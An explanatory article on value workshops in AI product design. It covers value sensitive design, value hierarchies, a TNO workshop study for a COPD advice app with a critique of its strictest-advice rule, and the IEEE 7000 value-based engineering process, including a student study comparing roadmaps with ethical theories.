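# Value workshops for AI products: how lawyers, engineers, ethicists and users agree on values early in design

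## What a value workshop is and where the practice comes from

A value workshop is a facilitated meeting in which people with different roles identify, discuss and rank the values a product should respect. A value here means something a person or group considers important in life, such as autonomy, privacy or health. Some teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) products hold these workshops before or soon after development starts. They invite lawyers, engineers, ethicists, experts in the field where people will use the product, and people it will affect.

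Every development team settles questions of value, often without noticing. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, discuss an app that advises lung patients when to contact a doctor. If the threshold is low, more patients turn up at crowded practices, but if it is high, some get help too late. The choice of data raises similar questions. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select returns for a fraud check. Its engineers may leave out ethnicity for fairness but keep the postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. Default settings matter too. In 1999 the two leading web browsers still accepted every cookie (a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer) unless the user changed the settings, as they had in 1995, and new users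 saw no notice of this. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, list that default among the browsers' failings on informed consent.

Such a choice is harder to change once other parts of the product depend on it. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows how the design of a health app can depend on what "privacy" means. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a database that records what each user has agreed to share and with whom, plus a screen where users can change their minds. If privacy means that information flows only where the norms of its setting allow, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to establish those norms before they lay out the data flows. A team that builds for secrecy and learns after launch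 that its users wanted control will have to rebuild its database.

### Who attends, and what the meeting should produce

Lawyers know which values are already legal duties and what form those duties take. European data protection law, for example, often treats privacy as a matter of informed consent. Engineers know which designs are feasible and what each would cost. Experts in the field know how values conflict in daily practice. Ziegfeld and colleagues note, however, that these experts are less familiar with tested instruments for measuring things like well-being, so the organisers may have to take those from the literature.

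In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) want ethicists to search the literature for value tensions, meaning situations in which serving one value, or one group's values, makes it harder to serve another. The ethicists would then write cases for stakeholders to discuss, and state which ethical framework guides their own work.

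The same authors' invented case of Helena, who is 81 and lives alone, illustrates what the people affected can add. After she has a fall, her children want a camera in her living room. She refuses and does not explain. She is in a relationship with a neighbour and is sure her children would disapprove, and she has grown fond of the regular visits that the camera might replace. An engineer could write "privacy" on a list without meeting her, but would probably not guess the relationship or her fondness for the visits. Real products have failed for similar reasons. Emergency pendants for older people often end up in drawers because the wearers fear ageist stereotypes.

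An invitation to take part lets people comment on a project but does not give them decision authority, which is the power to change or stop it. Moerenhout and colleagues warn that a company can ignore its ethicists' recommendations and still call the product ethical because ethicists took part. They would prefer a central body or a grant to pay the ethicists. If the company pays, they suggest a contract that protects the ethicists' independence, for example by letting them publish their findings.

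A good workshop leaves the team with a list of values in order of priority, requirements that engineers can build and test, and limits that the product may not cross. The World Economic Forum's 2024 white paper *AI Value Alignment* calls these limits "red lines". Umbrello and van de Poel distinguish such limits from ordinary requirements. Values that a design should promote become criteria to meet as far as possible, while values that it should respect become conditions that any acceptable design has to meet. In their example of a pandemic app, good health is a value to promote and autonomy is a value to respect.

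People use the phrase "value alignment" for two activities. In machine learning it usually means training a model to behave as intended, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. The World Economic Forum puts such techniques under the same heading as stakeholder consultations and staff training. IBM's *Value alignment*, an undated guide for design teams, uses the phrase for the work of designers, who find out users' values with the help of researchers, policymakers and academics, and design accordingly. Its example is a hotel voice assistant that deletes captured audio every five seconds while it waits for its wake word. Value workshops belong with this second activity. Participants decide what the product should do, and there are several ways to carry out the decision, including training a model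 and collecting less data.

### Value sensitive design

Much of the practice comes from value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, researchers identify the stakeholders (anyone who builds a system, uses it or is affected by it), which values are involved and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to find out how people understand and rank the values. In technical investigations, they study which values an existing technology supports or hinders, or design a new one.

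An early project on browser cookies used all three kinds of investigation. The researchers first analysed informed consent and arrived at five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They judged successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer by these criteria, then redesigned the Mozilla browser. Its new sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and green otherwise, and users could click an entry to open that cookie's controls. After trying out the redesign, the researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and accept or decline automatically. Friedman and colleagues want designers to repeat the investigations and let each inform the others because trials can change a team's idea of what a value requires, as they did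 here.

The approach also gave the field the distinction between direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who do not but are affected by its use. The standard example is medical records systems, whose designers considered hospitals, doctors, nurses and insurers but paid too little attention to patients. For some systems, every human being could count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like a city planner who uses a traffic simulation and lives in the district it covers.

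Researchers who apply the approach to AI often leave parts of it out. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 AI studies that used it. Researchers carried out all three kinds of investigation in 21 of them, but only one study reported repeating any. Autonomy came up in 17 studies and privacy in 15. Most of the values came from the literature or the researchers, and fewer came from stakeholders. Only one study mentioned generative AI. The reviewers excluded studies that altered or extended the approach, so these figures describe only its original form.

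### From a value to a requirement

Value elicitation is finding out which of people's values are relevant to a system. Value specification is working out what a value means for that system and what the system must do as a result. A group can finish elicitation in an afternoon and still not have requirements specific enough for an engineer to build from.

The best-known tool for specification is the value hierarchy of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. It is a chart with general values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on one of his lectures, uses the example of housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm that serves it is that hens should have enough living space. This norm leads to requirements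 such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. Designers can also start at the bottom and ask what each requirement is for, which brings out values that nobody had stated.

Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. This is a serious gap for workshops on AI products, because a group that fills in a hierarchy has already accepted that the product will exist.

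Moving down the hierarchy from values to requirements takes judgement, so two competent groups can derive different requirements from the same value. According to Cociancig and Heuer, researchers who report this step mostly say that they translated values into requirements but explain little about how. Ziegfeld and colleagues add that the hierarchy comes with little practical guidance on how to get its contents from stakeholders, which is partly why they devised their own workshop method.

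When people disagree, a hierarchy helps them find out where. They may share a value but understand it differently, or agree on a norm but dispute the number a requirement sets. Van de Poel points out that people can also agree on a set of requirements while still disagreeing about the values behind them. That agreement may be enough for a design team.

Tensions between the values themselves need other remedies. For example, a lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such a conflict. Designers can put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, specify one of the values differently so that the requirements no longer clash, or invent a design that avoids the clash. Stakeholders who disagree can also negotiate, but he cautions that a compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful among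 them.

Software engineers came to the same problem through requirements engineering, the part of their discipline that establishes what a system must do. For *Value-based requirements engineering*, Thew and Sutcliffe (2017) interviewed 12 requirements analysts in industry. Most thought that they gained insight into people's values by luck, on days when they were perceptive, and novices said they would not usually consider values until a project was in trouble. Some analysts did not want to ask about values directly because it seemed out of place in a technical job. Thew and Sutcliffe's method gives analysts a classification of values, motivations and emotions, with topics of conversation that may bring each one out and advice on what to do about it. Analysts treat an emotional reaction as a clue that a proposal affects something the person values. In an industrial trial, all four analysts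 used the method, some as an agenda and others to help interpret what stakeholders had told them.

The Value Story workshop, from the same discipline, connects value elicitation to user stories, the short statements of what a user wants that many software teams use to plan their work. User stories from these workshops reflected values better than those from ordinary requirements workshops. However, they scored lower on size, testability and ease of estimating the effort, so a team would still have to add detail before planning with them.

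### How a workshop usually runs

The organisers first list the stakeholders, prepare a plain description of the system and often write value scenarios, which are short stories that show how using the system affects different people. The stories help because most people can recognise a value in a concrete situation but struggle to name it beforehand. Participants then make notes on their own for a few minutes, so that the more outspoken do not set the direction. In the group discussion that follows, a facilitator asks for reasons and helps participants express them as values. Next, the participants rank the values or the factors each value depends on. The team translates the result into requirements, and someone records which values the group considered, what it decided and why. Some methods follow a different order. In the Dutch *Begeleidingsethiek* ("guidance ethics"), for instance, participants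 begin with the good and bad effects a technology might have, infer the values from those, and then look for measures that change the technology, its surroundings or its users' behaviour.

### Whether the values people hold are the right ones

A record of what people value does not show that they are right to value it. Van de Poel observes that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) respond to the criticism that value sensitive design offers no way to tell moral values from mere preferences. They conclude that its practitioners should add a mid-level ethical theory. One candidate is the set of four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Moerenhout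 and colleagues doubt that these principles are adequate for technology like Helena's camera. They let the ethicists on the project choose the framework, as long as they state which one they are using.

Friedman and her co-author David Hendry declined to adopt any one ethical theory because moral philosophers themselves disagree. Researchers in the field have mostly followed them. Cociancig and Heuer found that only two of their 37 studies derived values from an explicit ethical theory. IEEE 7000, a standard for ethical system design, uses three theories as prompts for discussion, and none is treated as decisive. Van de Poel relies on deliberation. Participants examine the reasons for each value together and stay open to values that nobody has mentioned, and neither the designers nor their client may settle the matter alone. The result depends on who takes part, and the organisers may have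 overlooked a crucial group. Stakeholders may also fail to put an important value into words. Umbrello and van de Poel would therefore check the values a group identifies against a fixed list for AI, such as the four principles of the European Union's expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

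## A lung-disease app: from patients' stories to rules for the advice it gives

Ziegfeld and colleagues at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, published their workshop method in October 2025. They intended it for AI systems that adjust their own behaviour, for which the fixed requirements of a value hierarchy would not be enough. Stakeholders would have to decide what range of behaviour they accept, and in which circumstances. Guidance ethics was too general for this purpose.

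They tried the method on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which obstructs the airways and has no cure. Patients have flare-ups, when their symptoms suddenly worsen, and they recover better if treatment starts early. *An autonomous mobile system for the management of COPD* (Van der Heijden, Lucas and colleagues, 2013) describes the original version. The patient answered eight yes-or-no questions on a smartphone, such as whether breathlessness was worse than usual, then blew into a device that measures lung function and clipped an oxygen sensor to a finger. A Bayesian network, a model that links symptoms and causes by probabilities, used the answers to estimate the risk of a flare-up. With no information about the patient, it estimated the risk at 11%. A worse cough raised the estimate to 17%, and a worse cough with wheezing raised it to 46%.

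Two lung specialists chose the variables for this model and explained which ones influence which. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities one test case at a time until the expert found the predictions acceptable. A later version asked 12 questions and also gave advice, from breathing techniques to contacting a professional the same day. *A Smart Mobile Health Tool Versus a Paper Action Plan* (Boer, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) reports that a panel of clinicians built the decision tree behind that advice. So doctors had already decided on medical grounds when a patient should call for help. Ziegfeld and colleagues reopened the question because the answer also affects how much care is left for everyone else.

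### From patients' experiences to three scenarios

The researchers began with a focus group in which a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two people with COPD discussed their experiences and the dilemmas they faced in managing the disease. The researchers used these accounts to create two personas, fictional characters who represent different types of user and have their own experiences, opinions and values. They then wrote three value scenarios about responsibility, the focus group's main concern. Each scenario specified what the app did and described a dilemma that its use might cause.

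For *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), researchers showed people scenarios about smart home cameras. Participants compared the scenarios with their own lives, disputed them, worked out further consequences and sometimes imagined alternatives. The researchers think that keeping the scenarios short, everyday and close to the present may have helped, but they did not test this.

It also matters who writes the stories. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers use scenarios most often to gather stakeholders' needs and values, and that this use tends to go with consultation, the least involved form of participation. The Aerial project fits this pattern. Two patients supplied experiences, but the researchers chose the theme, wrote the scenarios and took them to a different group of people. That group found new things to discuss in each of the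 three scenarios, so a fourth on another theme might well have brought out more.

### Ten values from a two-hour discussion

Three staff members from the researchers' own institute attended the identification workshop, chosen because they were available. The scenarios hung on the wall as large posters, and participants also had a summary of the app and a list of common healthcare values. For each scenario, the facilitator asked how the app should behave and why, and which considerations mattered. Participants wrote on sticky notes alone for five minutes. They then shared their thoughts while the facilitator took notes on a poster and pressed them for reasons.

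One participant said that a COPD patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough", which left open who decides when a visit is justified. The group later compared a smoker with a non-smoker who takes care to live healthily and has milder symptoms. They asked whether it is fair for the app to send the smoker to the doctor more often, when the non-smoker might also want an occasional visit, perhaps for social support. One participant thought that smokers who feel judged would be less willing to disclose that they smoke, that they have a right to keep it private, and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another pointed out that an app that ignores smoking and exercise may relieve symptoms without treating their causes, which is unsustainable for the patient and the health service.

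The researchers grouped recurring themes from the transcripts, notes and feedback into ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. They placed quality of life and social connection under well-being, and care free of judgement under fairness. A designer given only this list would not learn that fairness included a worry about how the app treats smokers.

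Participants found it hard to name values, probably because people rarely do so in conversation. They gave personal examples or opinions instead. The facilitator rephrased these as values and checked the wording with participants where possible, and the researchers categorised the rest afterwards. This gives the organisers a lot of influence. The remark about coughs, for instance, could go under pressure on healthcare, sustainable healthcare or responsibility, and only the first went on to the second workshop.

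The printed list of values sometimes helped participants find words, and Ziegfeld and colleagues suggest that future groups use it more so that they overlook fewer values. A list can also influence people's answers, though. To avoid this in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT draft four scenarios about social robots, removed every reference to moral values, and asked participants to identify the values on their own. Ready-made questionnaires such as the Schwartz Value Survey give people a fixed set of values to rank, so they don't have to name any themselves. But many of these questionnaires don't capture the reasons behind people's choices, which Ziegfeld and colleagues wanted to know.

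### Breaking a value into things an app could measure

To save time, the researchers continued with only three of the ten values: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. All three had been prominent in the earlier discussions, and they differ in how abstract they are and whose interests they concern.

The researchers searched the literature for measurable factors that make it easier or harder to uphold a value, because an app cannot apply a threshold to "well-being" itself. They call these factors contributors. Pain and stress, for example, are contributors to well-being, and each can be measured on a scale. Participants in the second workshop said they could have named some contributors themselves, but that the literature gave a wider and more varied set.

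Contributors affect one another, and some belong to more than one value. Pain can disturb sleep and increase stress, while social support contributes to both a patient's autonomy and social well-being. The values also affect one another. Patients in poor health put pressure on the health service, which can then leave them worse off. The app's advice affects the contributors and should respond to them. Advice to take medication should reduce pain, and a rise in pain should change the advice.

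These links make it hard to set a threshold for one contributor at a time. Ziegfeld and colleagues describe a patient whose moderate pain would normally call for home care, but who is lonely and would find a doctor's attention comforting. If loneliness lowers the threshold for a visit, but practices are overcrowded, how lonely must the patient be to justify one? The researchers designed something like a board game to help a group work through such questions without getting lost.

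### The gameboard

The researchers planned the specification workshop for two and a half hours. Its three participants, recruited through the researchers' networks, were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. The researchers reduced the app's advice to three options, each with a different colour of poker chip: green for home care without medication, yellow for self-treatment with medication, and red for contacting a healthcare professional that day. The workshop then had five steps.

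1. Each participant sorted a set of contributor cards alone, discarded the less relevant ones and could add others on blank cards. Each then chose a personal top three and explained it, and the group agreed on a joint top three.
2. The group ranked these three along an arrow on the board. The gaps between cards showed relative weight, so one card at the top and two close together far below meant that the first counted for much more.
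3. Every contributor had a paper strip with five labelled levels. The group placed chips on each level to show which advice would be acceptable there, and could put more than one colour on a level.
4. Participants looked at combinations of contributors and changed the chips where one contributor altered what was acceptable for another.
5. The facilitator asked about exceptional circumstances. In a pandemic, for instance, a group might decide to send only patients with very severe breathlessness to a doctor.

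An earlier pilot shows what the fourth step can produce. Its participants thought that moderate pain, level 3 on the scale, should usually lead to medication. But they decided that a patient with this much pain who was also at level 5 on the adherence scale, meaning that the patient does not comply with therapy at all, should see a doctor. More advice to take medicine would be of little use to someone who does not take it, but a doctor could explain why it matters and find out what is stopping the patient.

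Participants in the main workshop immediately changed the researchers' list. They explained that pain matters less in COPD and that the prepared cards left out shortness of breath, a frequent symptom. They wrote a card for it and put it in their top three. The omission was surprising because the original app's first question was about breathlessness. Ziegfeld and colleagues recommend that experts in the field review the contributors before a workshop.

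The new card had no scale, so the group used the one for urgency. Participants said that the labels fitted, but using that scale makes the result harder to interpret. How urgently a patient needs help is close to what the app's advice should tell them, and a red chip on "very urgent" doesn't show how breathless someone must be to count as very urgent.

The paper contradicts itself about the rest of the top three. It first lists shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence, but later reports that the group left lifestyle out because it seemed too similar to adherence and they preferred to discuss a range of contributors. A developer would need to know which account is right, because if lifestyle counts, the app may treat smokers differently, which one participant in the first workshop had objected to.

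### What the strictest-advice rule costs

When the group considered several contributors together, it agreed that the strictest advice should prevail. If the advice for any contributor is to contact a professional, that overrides milder advice for the others. Participants justified this rule by saying they preferred to prevent illness and be on the safe side.

The rule is easy to write down. Give home care the number 1, medication 2 and contact with a professional 3, and let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the advice that each contributor would call for on its own. Then

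advice = max(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃).

If a patient's breathlessness and lifestyle each indicate home care (1) but their adherence indicates a professional (3), the result is max(1, 1, 3) = 3. If a level has chips of two colours, the team would first have to decide which colour counts.

A maximum cannot represent two problems that are more serious together than either is alone. In the pilot's example, pain at level 3 calls for medication (2), but the pilot group wanted a patient who also had very poor adherence (level 5) to see a doctor (3). The formula gives max(2, 3) = 3 only if very poor adherence calls for a doctor by itself, and the app would then send every patient with very poor adherence to a doctor, even those with no pain. If poor adherence matters only when there is pain to treat, its own number must be lower than 3, and the formula gives 2, which is wrong. The lonely patient with moderate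 pain raises the same difficulty.

The rule also means that the ranking in step 2 affects only which contributors count, because a red level on the least important contributor overrides a green level on the most important one.

The main drawback is extra visits. In an invented case, 1,000 patients use the app on the same day, and each contributor is at a red level for 50 of them. With one contributor, the app sends 50 patients to a professional. With three, it sends 50 if the same patients are red on all three, 150 if no patient is red on more than one, and about 143 if the contributors vary independently (1,000 × (1 − 0.95³)). Six independent contributors would bring the number to about 265. Under this rule, adding a contributor can increase referrals but never reduce them, so a team that measures more things in order to respect more values will tend to send more people to a professional.

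False alarms are a problem even with a single risk estimate. Van der Heijden's team tested its model on 2,849 daily records from 13 patients in London, and 406 of the records came from flare-ups. At the best cut-off, the model caught 88% of the flare-up records and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, or roughly 357 correct alarms and 489 false ones. The team put off the final decision on how to balance missed flare-ups against false alarms until it had more data.

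But advice to contact a doctor does not always lead to a visit. Boer and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 43 patients used the later version of the app and 44 used a paper action plan. Over 12 months, patients in both groups had an average of 1.6 unscheduled consultations for breathing complaints. They contacted a professional in 33% of flare-ups with the app and 36% with the paper plan. Half of the app users with recorded data opened it seven times or fewer. The app did not significantly increase the number of weeks without a flare-up, which averaged 30.6 with the app and 28.0 with the paper plan.

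The trial gives only limited reassurance about the workshop's rule. It was small, and its results are compatible with anything from half as many consultations to 60% more. It also tested the clinicians' decision tree, which may be more or less cautious than the rule the workshop participants chose. Radboudumc (2022), the university medical centre in Nijmegen, gave a more favourable report on MonitAir, a similar commercial app. It announced that a study for the Dutch health ministry had found a very positive balance of social costs and benefits. The centre helped to develop MonitAir, so it is not a neutral source.

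### Who was missing, and what happened to the result

Pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the researchers brought to the second workshop. Yet participants agreed that the app should not take staff shortages into account, because shortages should not limit a patient's care. Both versions of the joint top three contain only contributors to well-being and autonomy. The resulting rule does not account for other patients waiting for an appointment.

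Participants refused partly on principle and partly because they believed that shortages of staff or medicines are uncommon in COPD care. One of them said that cancer would be different. Ziegfeld and colleagues accept that the answers might change considerably if shortages arose, and they advise organisers to check and record such assumptions.

Other participants might also have given different answers. The general practitioner and practice assistant from the focus group, who would have to deal with the extra visits, did not help set the thresholds. Neither did the focus group's two patients, and the only patient who did was also a doctor. Health insurers did not attend either workshop, and Ziegfeld and colleagues leave open how to reconcile insurers' priorities with those of users.

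Such work often leaves out values that concern more than individuals. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a review that screened 819 articles and found only nine that made meaningful use of value sensitive design for AI in healthcare. Most of the nine dealt with values of individuals, such as trust and autonomy, and largely left out equity, justice and the accountability of institutions. The TNO researchers did better at first, since their ten values included fairness, sustainable healthcare and pressure on healthcare. But they dropped fairness and sustainable healthcare when they narrowed the list to three, and the participants set aside much of what fell under pressure on healthcare.

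The researchers could have raised the conflict with the group, since someone in the first workshop had already noticed that some of the values were in tension. In the second workshop, the researchers chose not to steer the discussion towards those tensions because they wanted to see what would emerge by itself. They suggest more guided discussion of known conflicts next time.

Another remedy is to ask for thresholds twice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a series of six workshops in which participants set minimum thresholds for five scenarios, each with AI more deeply involved in a patient's care. Participants set the thresholds again after learning what transparency tools can and cannot do, and the organisers use only the second set to choose priorities for the final workshop. A second round for Aerial could begin with an estimate of how many visits the strictest-advice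 rule would add.

Developers would have to change the app's questions to implement the group's rule. In Aerial, patients answer yes-or-no questions about changes in symptoms, physical limitations and emotions. The rule requires five levels of breathlessness and some measure of adherence, and perhaps of lifestyle. Questions about smoking would again raise the first workshop's concern that people who feel judged will not answer truthfully.

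Fixed thresholds also don't account for how the effects of advice change over time. Home care may at first make a patient feel more autonomous, but after weeks the patient may feel unsupported and overwhelmed. The researchers hope eventually to build a "moral model", a computational model that keeps a system's behaviour within limits set by stakeholders. They did not build one from these workshops, and they present the results mainly as an illustration of the method. They still do not know what form a group's judgements should take for a mathematical model to use them, and they want to repeat the workshops with participants who better represent the people involved in COPD care.

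## A standard that uses three ethical theories as prompts: IEEE 7000 and its tests in Vienna

In the COPD workshops, participants struggled to put values into words, and the researchers took only three of the ten values further. IEEE 7000 is a technical standard with a procedure for finding values, deciding which come first, and turning the result into requirements that engineers can test. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, released it in September 2021 after five years of work. In 2022 it also became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

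IEEE 7000 is based on a method called value-based engineering. Sarah Spiekermann, who chairs the Institute for Information Systems and Society at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna), first sketched it in a 2016 book. According to WU Vienna's *Value-based Engineering with ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000*, she was vice-chair of the standard from the beginning. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) acknowledge that value sensitive design has more than 200 case studies, but object that it never gave companies a repeatable process. Their own process is meant to leave a written trail from each value to the part of the system that serves it. Spiekermann and her doctoral students also ran the tests described below.

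### From a description of the system to a ranked list of values

A project starts with a concept of operation, which describes what the system will do, who will use it and in what surroundings. Spiekermann's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists the next steps as value elicitation and ranking, ethical value requirements, and risk-based design. A separate transparency process runs alongside all of these steps.

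The standard also requires the organisation to be ready to include a wide group of stakeholders, run the project openly, commit to quality, have leaders who are dedicated to ethical values, and allow enough time and money. A "value lead" guides the work and should know moral philosophy, understand the technical side of values such as privacy, and have a good grasp of system development. Product managers, developers and executives should design the system together, so the value lead is not in charge of ethics.

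Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to look for values where people will use the system, and warn against starting from a published list of AI principles. Their example is two voice assistants' responses in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The Russian company Yandex's assistant replied that no one had said life was fun. The first answer conveys compassion and the second toughness, and a child who grows up with either assistant might learn from it. Neither value appears on the usual lists, which concentrate on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy.

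Spiekermann and Winkler also describe two groups of students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a clothes shop. One group had read a list of principles and named privacy as the most important ethical problem. The other group had not read the list, but had visited the shop and talked to customers. These students found that customers cared most about getting help on the spot, and that privacy mattered less to them if they got this help in return. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists influence people's answers. But only the second group had visited the shop, and the visit may explain the result better than the list does.

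To find values without a list, the team asks three questions, each drawn from a theory in moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism** judges actions by their consequences for everyone. Which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale?
- **Virtue ethics** is concerned with good character. How would the system affect the character of its stakeholders in the long term?
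- **Deontology**, or duty ethics, holds that people must follow certain principles whatever the consequences. Which of the team members' own maxims does the system affect, and which of these are so important that they want society to keep them?

If the system is for a culture with another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question drawn from that tradition. The project team and stakeholder representatives answer the questions together. Spiekermann and Winkler want the discussion to follow Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, in which, roughly, everyone affected may speak and good arguments count for more than rank.

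Using a theory as a prompt demands much less than applying it. Participants only list harms and benefits, whereas a utilitarian would weigh them against each other and choose the design with the best total. Kant, whose ethics inspired the third question, tested a maxim by asking whether a person could want everyone to act on it. The team instead writes down principles that its own members consider important, so a different team may write down different ones. The questions can therefore add values to a list without showing that the values on it are justified, which was the objection to value sensitive design.

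The team sorts the answers into clusters. Each cluster has a core value, which people usually want for its own sake and which comes up repeatedly, and value qualities, which are the specific forms that the core value takes in this setting. For example, users of a voice assistant might say that nobody should sell records of their speech or record them without permission, and both are qualities of privacy. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team completes each cluster from the law and the philosophical literature. For privacy, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation supplies much of what is missing.

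A project can easily produce ten clusters or more. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank them by their importance to the organisation, using seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities according to their own maxims.
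4. The priorities respect any ethical principles the organisation has already stated.
5. The organisation can commit to them in its business mission.
6. They preserve the environment as far as possible.
7. They take account of existing ethical guidelines.

At this point, laws and published principles can overrule what the people consulted said. Customers in the shop ranked help above privacy, but the retailer still has to obey data protection law, so privacy moves up the ranking at least far enough for the system to comply. The ranking determines what developers work on first. It therefore amounts to a trade-off whenever time or money runs out before they get to the lower values, even though Spiekermann and Winkler say that the method does not treat core values as trade-offs.

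After the ranking, the company decides whether to invest in the system. The method thus includes the question of whether the product should exist, which van de Poel's value hierarchy leaves out. Stakeholders can influence the decision, but the company has the authority to make it.

### From a ranked value to a numbered requirement

The team turns each pair of a core value and a value quality into an ethical value requirement. For the core value of privacy and the quality of informed consent, the requirement might be that users can consent easily, with information that they can find at once and that a layperson understands. Where possible, the team adds a measurable threshold so that someone can later test whether the system meets it.

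Some requirements concern the organisation more than the software. The shop's app might have a large green button for calling an assistant, but the button is of little use unless the retailer employs enough staff to answer the calls, so hiring them is part of the requirement. The COPD workshops had no step for identifying such requirements, although their app's advice to contact a professional is equally useless if no professional has time.

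For each technical requirement, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting it. The standard's term for such a danger is a threat, and the team designs a control for each one, meaning a system requirement that counters it. Some projects need a more thorough analysis because the law requires it, the system is risky, or the system involves a critical value such as health. In those projects, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, chooses controls to match, and documents the remaining risk.

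A value register records the whole chain under a system of numbers. An invented set of entries for a voice assistant might look like this:

| Number | Level | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Privacy |
| 1.1 | Value quality | Informed consent |
| 1.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | After one reading of the notice, nine out of ten lay testers can say what the assistant records and who receives it |
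| 1.1.1.1 | Threat | Users accept without reading because the notice is too long |
| 1.1.1.2 | Control | The notice has at most 40 words, and recording stays off until the user makes a choice |

An engineer who wonders two years later why the notice is so short can trace the limit back to privacy. The register also helps a company remember why it made or failed to make a decision about values. After launch, the team records whether the expected values have materialised. If they have not, or if unexpected harms appear, it can write a new requirement and repeat the risk analysis.

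Cociancig and Heuer found the explanation of this step lacking. A register would supply it, but another team could still decide that seven out of ten testers are enough.

### Roadmaps compared with ethical theories

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested whether the three theories help people find values that ordinary planning misses. They compared the theories with a product roadmap, a plan of the features a company will add to a product over time, based on technical trends, competitors and customers' needs. Roadmaps are a sensible baseline because many companies use them. In an industry survey that Bednar and Spiekermann cite, product managers listed maintaining the roadmap more often than any other activity (89%).

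The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. In the first semester, 12 of them planned an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, and 24 planned a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. A year later, another 35 students worked in 18 teams on a start-up's real telemedicine system, which the company's chief executive presented to them. Patients using the system first see a general practitioner online, who then refers them to specialists recommended by other doctors. Bednar and Spiekermann count each team as one participant, for a total of 54.

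The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a roadmap for their product. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the ethical theories, they analysed the same product again, using utilitarianism first, then virtue ethics and then deontology. They named the value behind each harm, benefit, virtue or maxim, then suggested features that would take it into account. Coders sorted the more than 2,000 ideas into 272 categories, 187 of which were values or virtues. Each idea counted only the first time a participant mentioned it. If a student wrote "privacy" in the roadmap, for example, it did not count again under utilitarianism.

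| Mean per participant or team | Product roadmap | Three theories |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| New value ideas | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Value classes covered | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The value classes are social, individual, technical, economic, environmental, and mixtures of these. Technical values, such as IT security and ease of use, made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% of those from the theories. Individual values, such as free time and control, made up 19% of the ideas in the roadmaps and 51% of those from the theories. The share of social values, such as human contact, was 2% in the roadmaps and 11% with the theories, while that of economic values was almost the same, at 15% and 14%. The adverse effects included exhaustion, a feeling of powerlessness, less attentive couriers,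 and children who become less creative because they play constantly with a digital toy.

An idea counts as original if few other participants working on the same product had it. If a participant has *k* ideas, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of participants who mentioned each of them, then

originality = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*.

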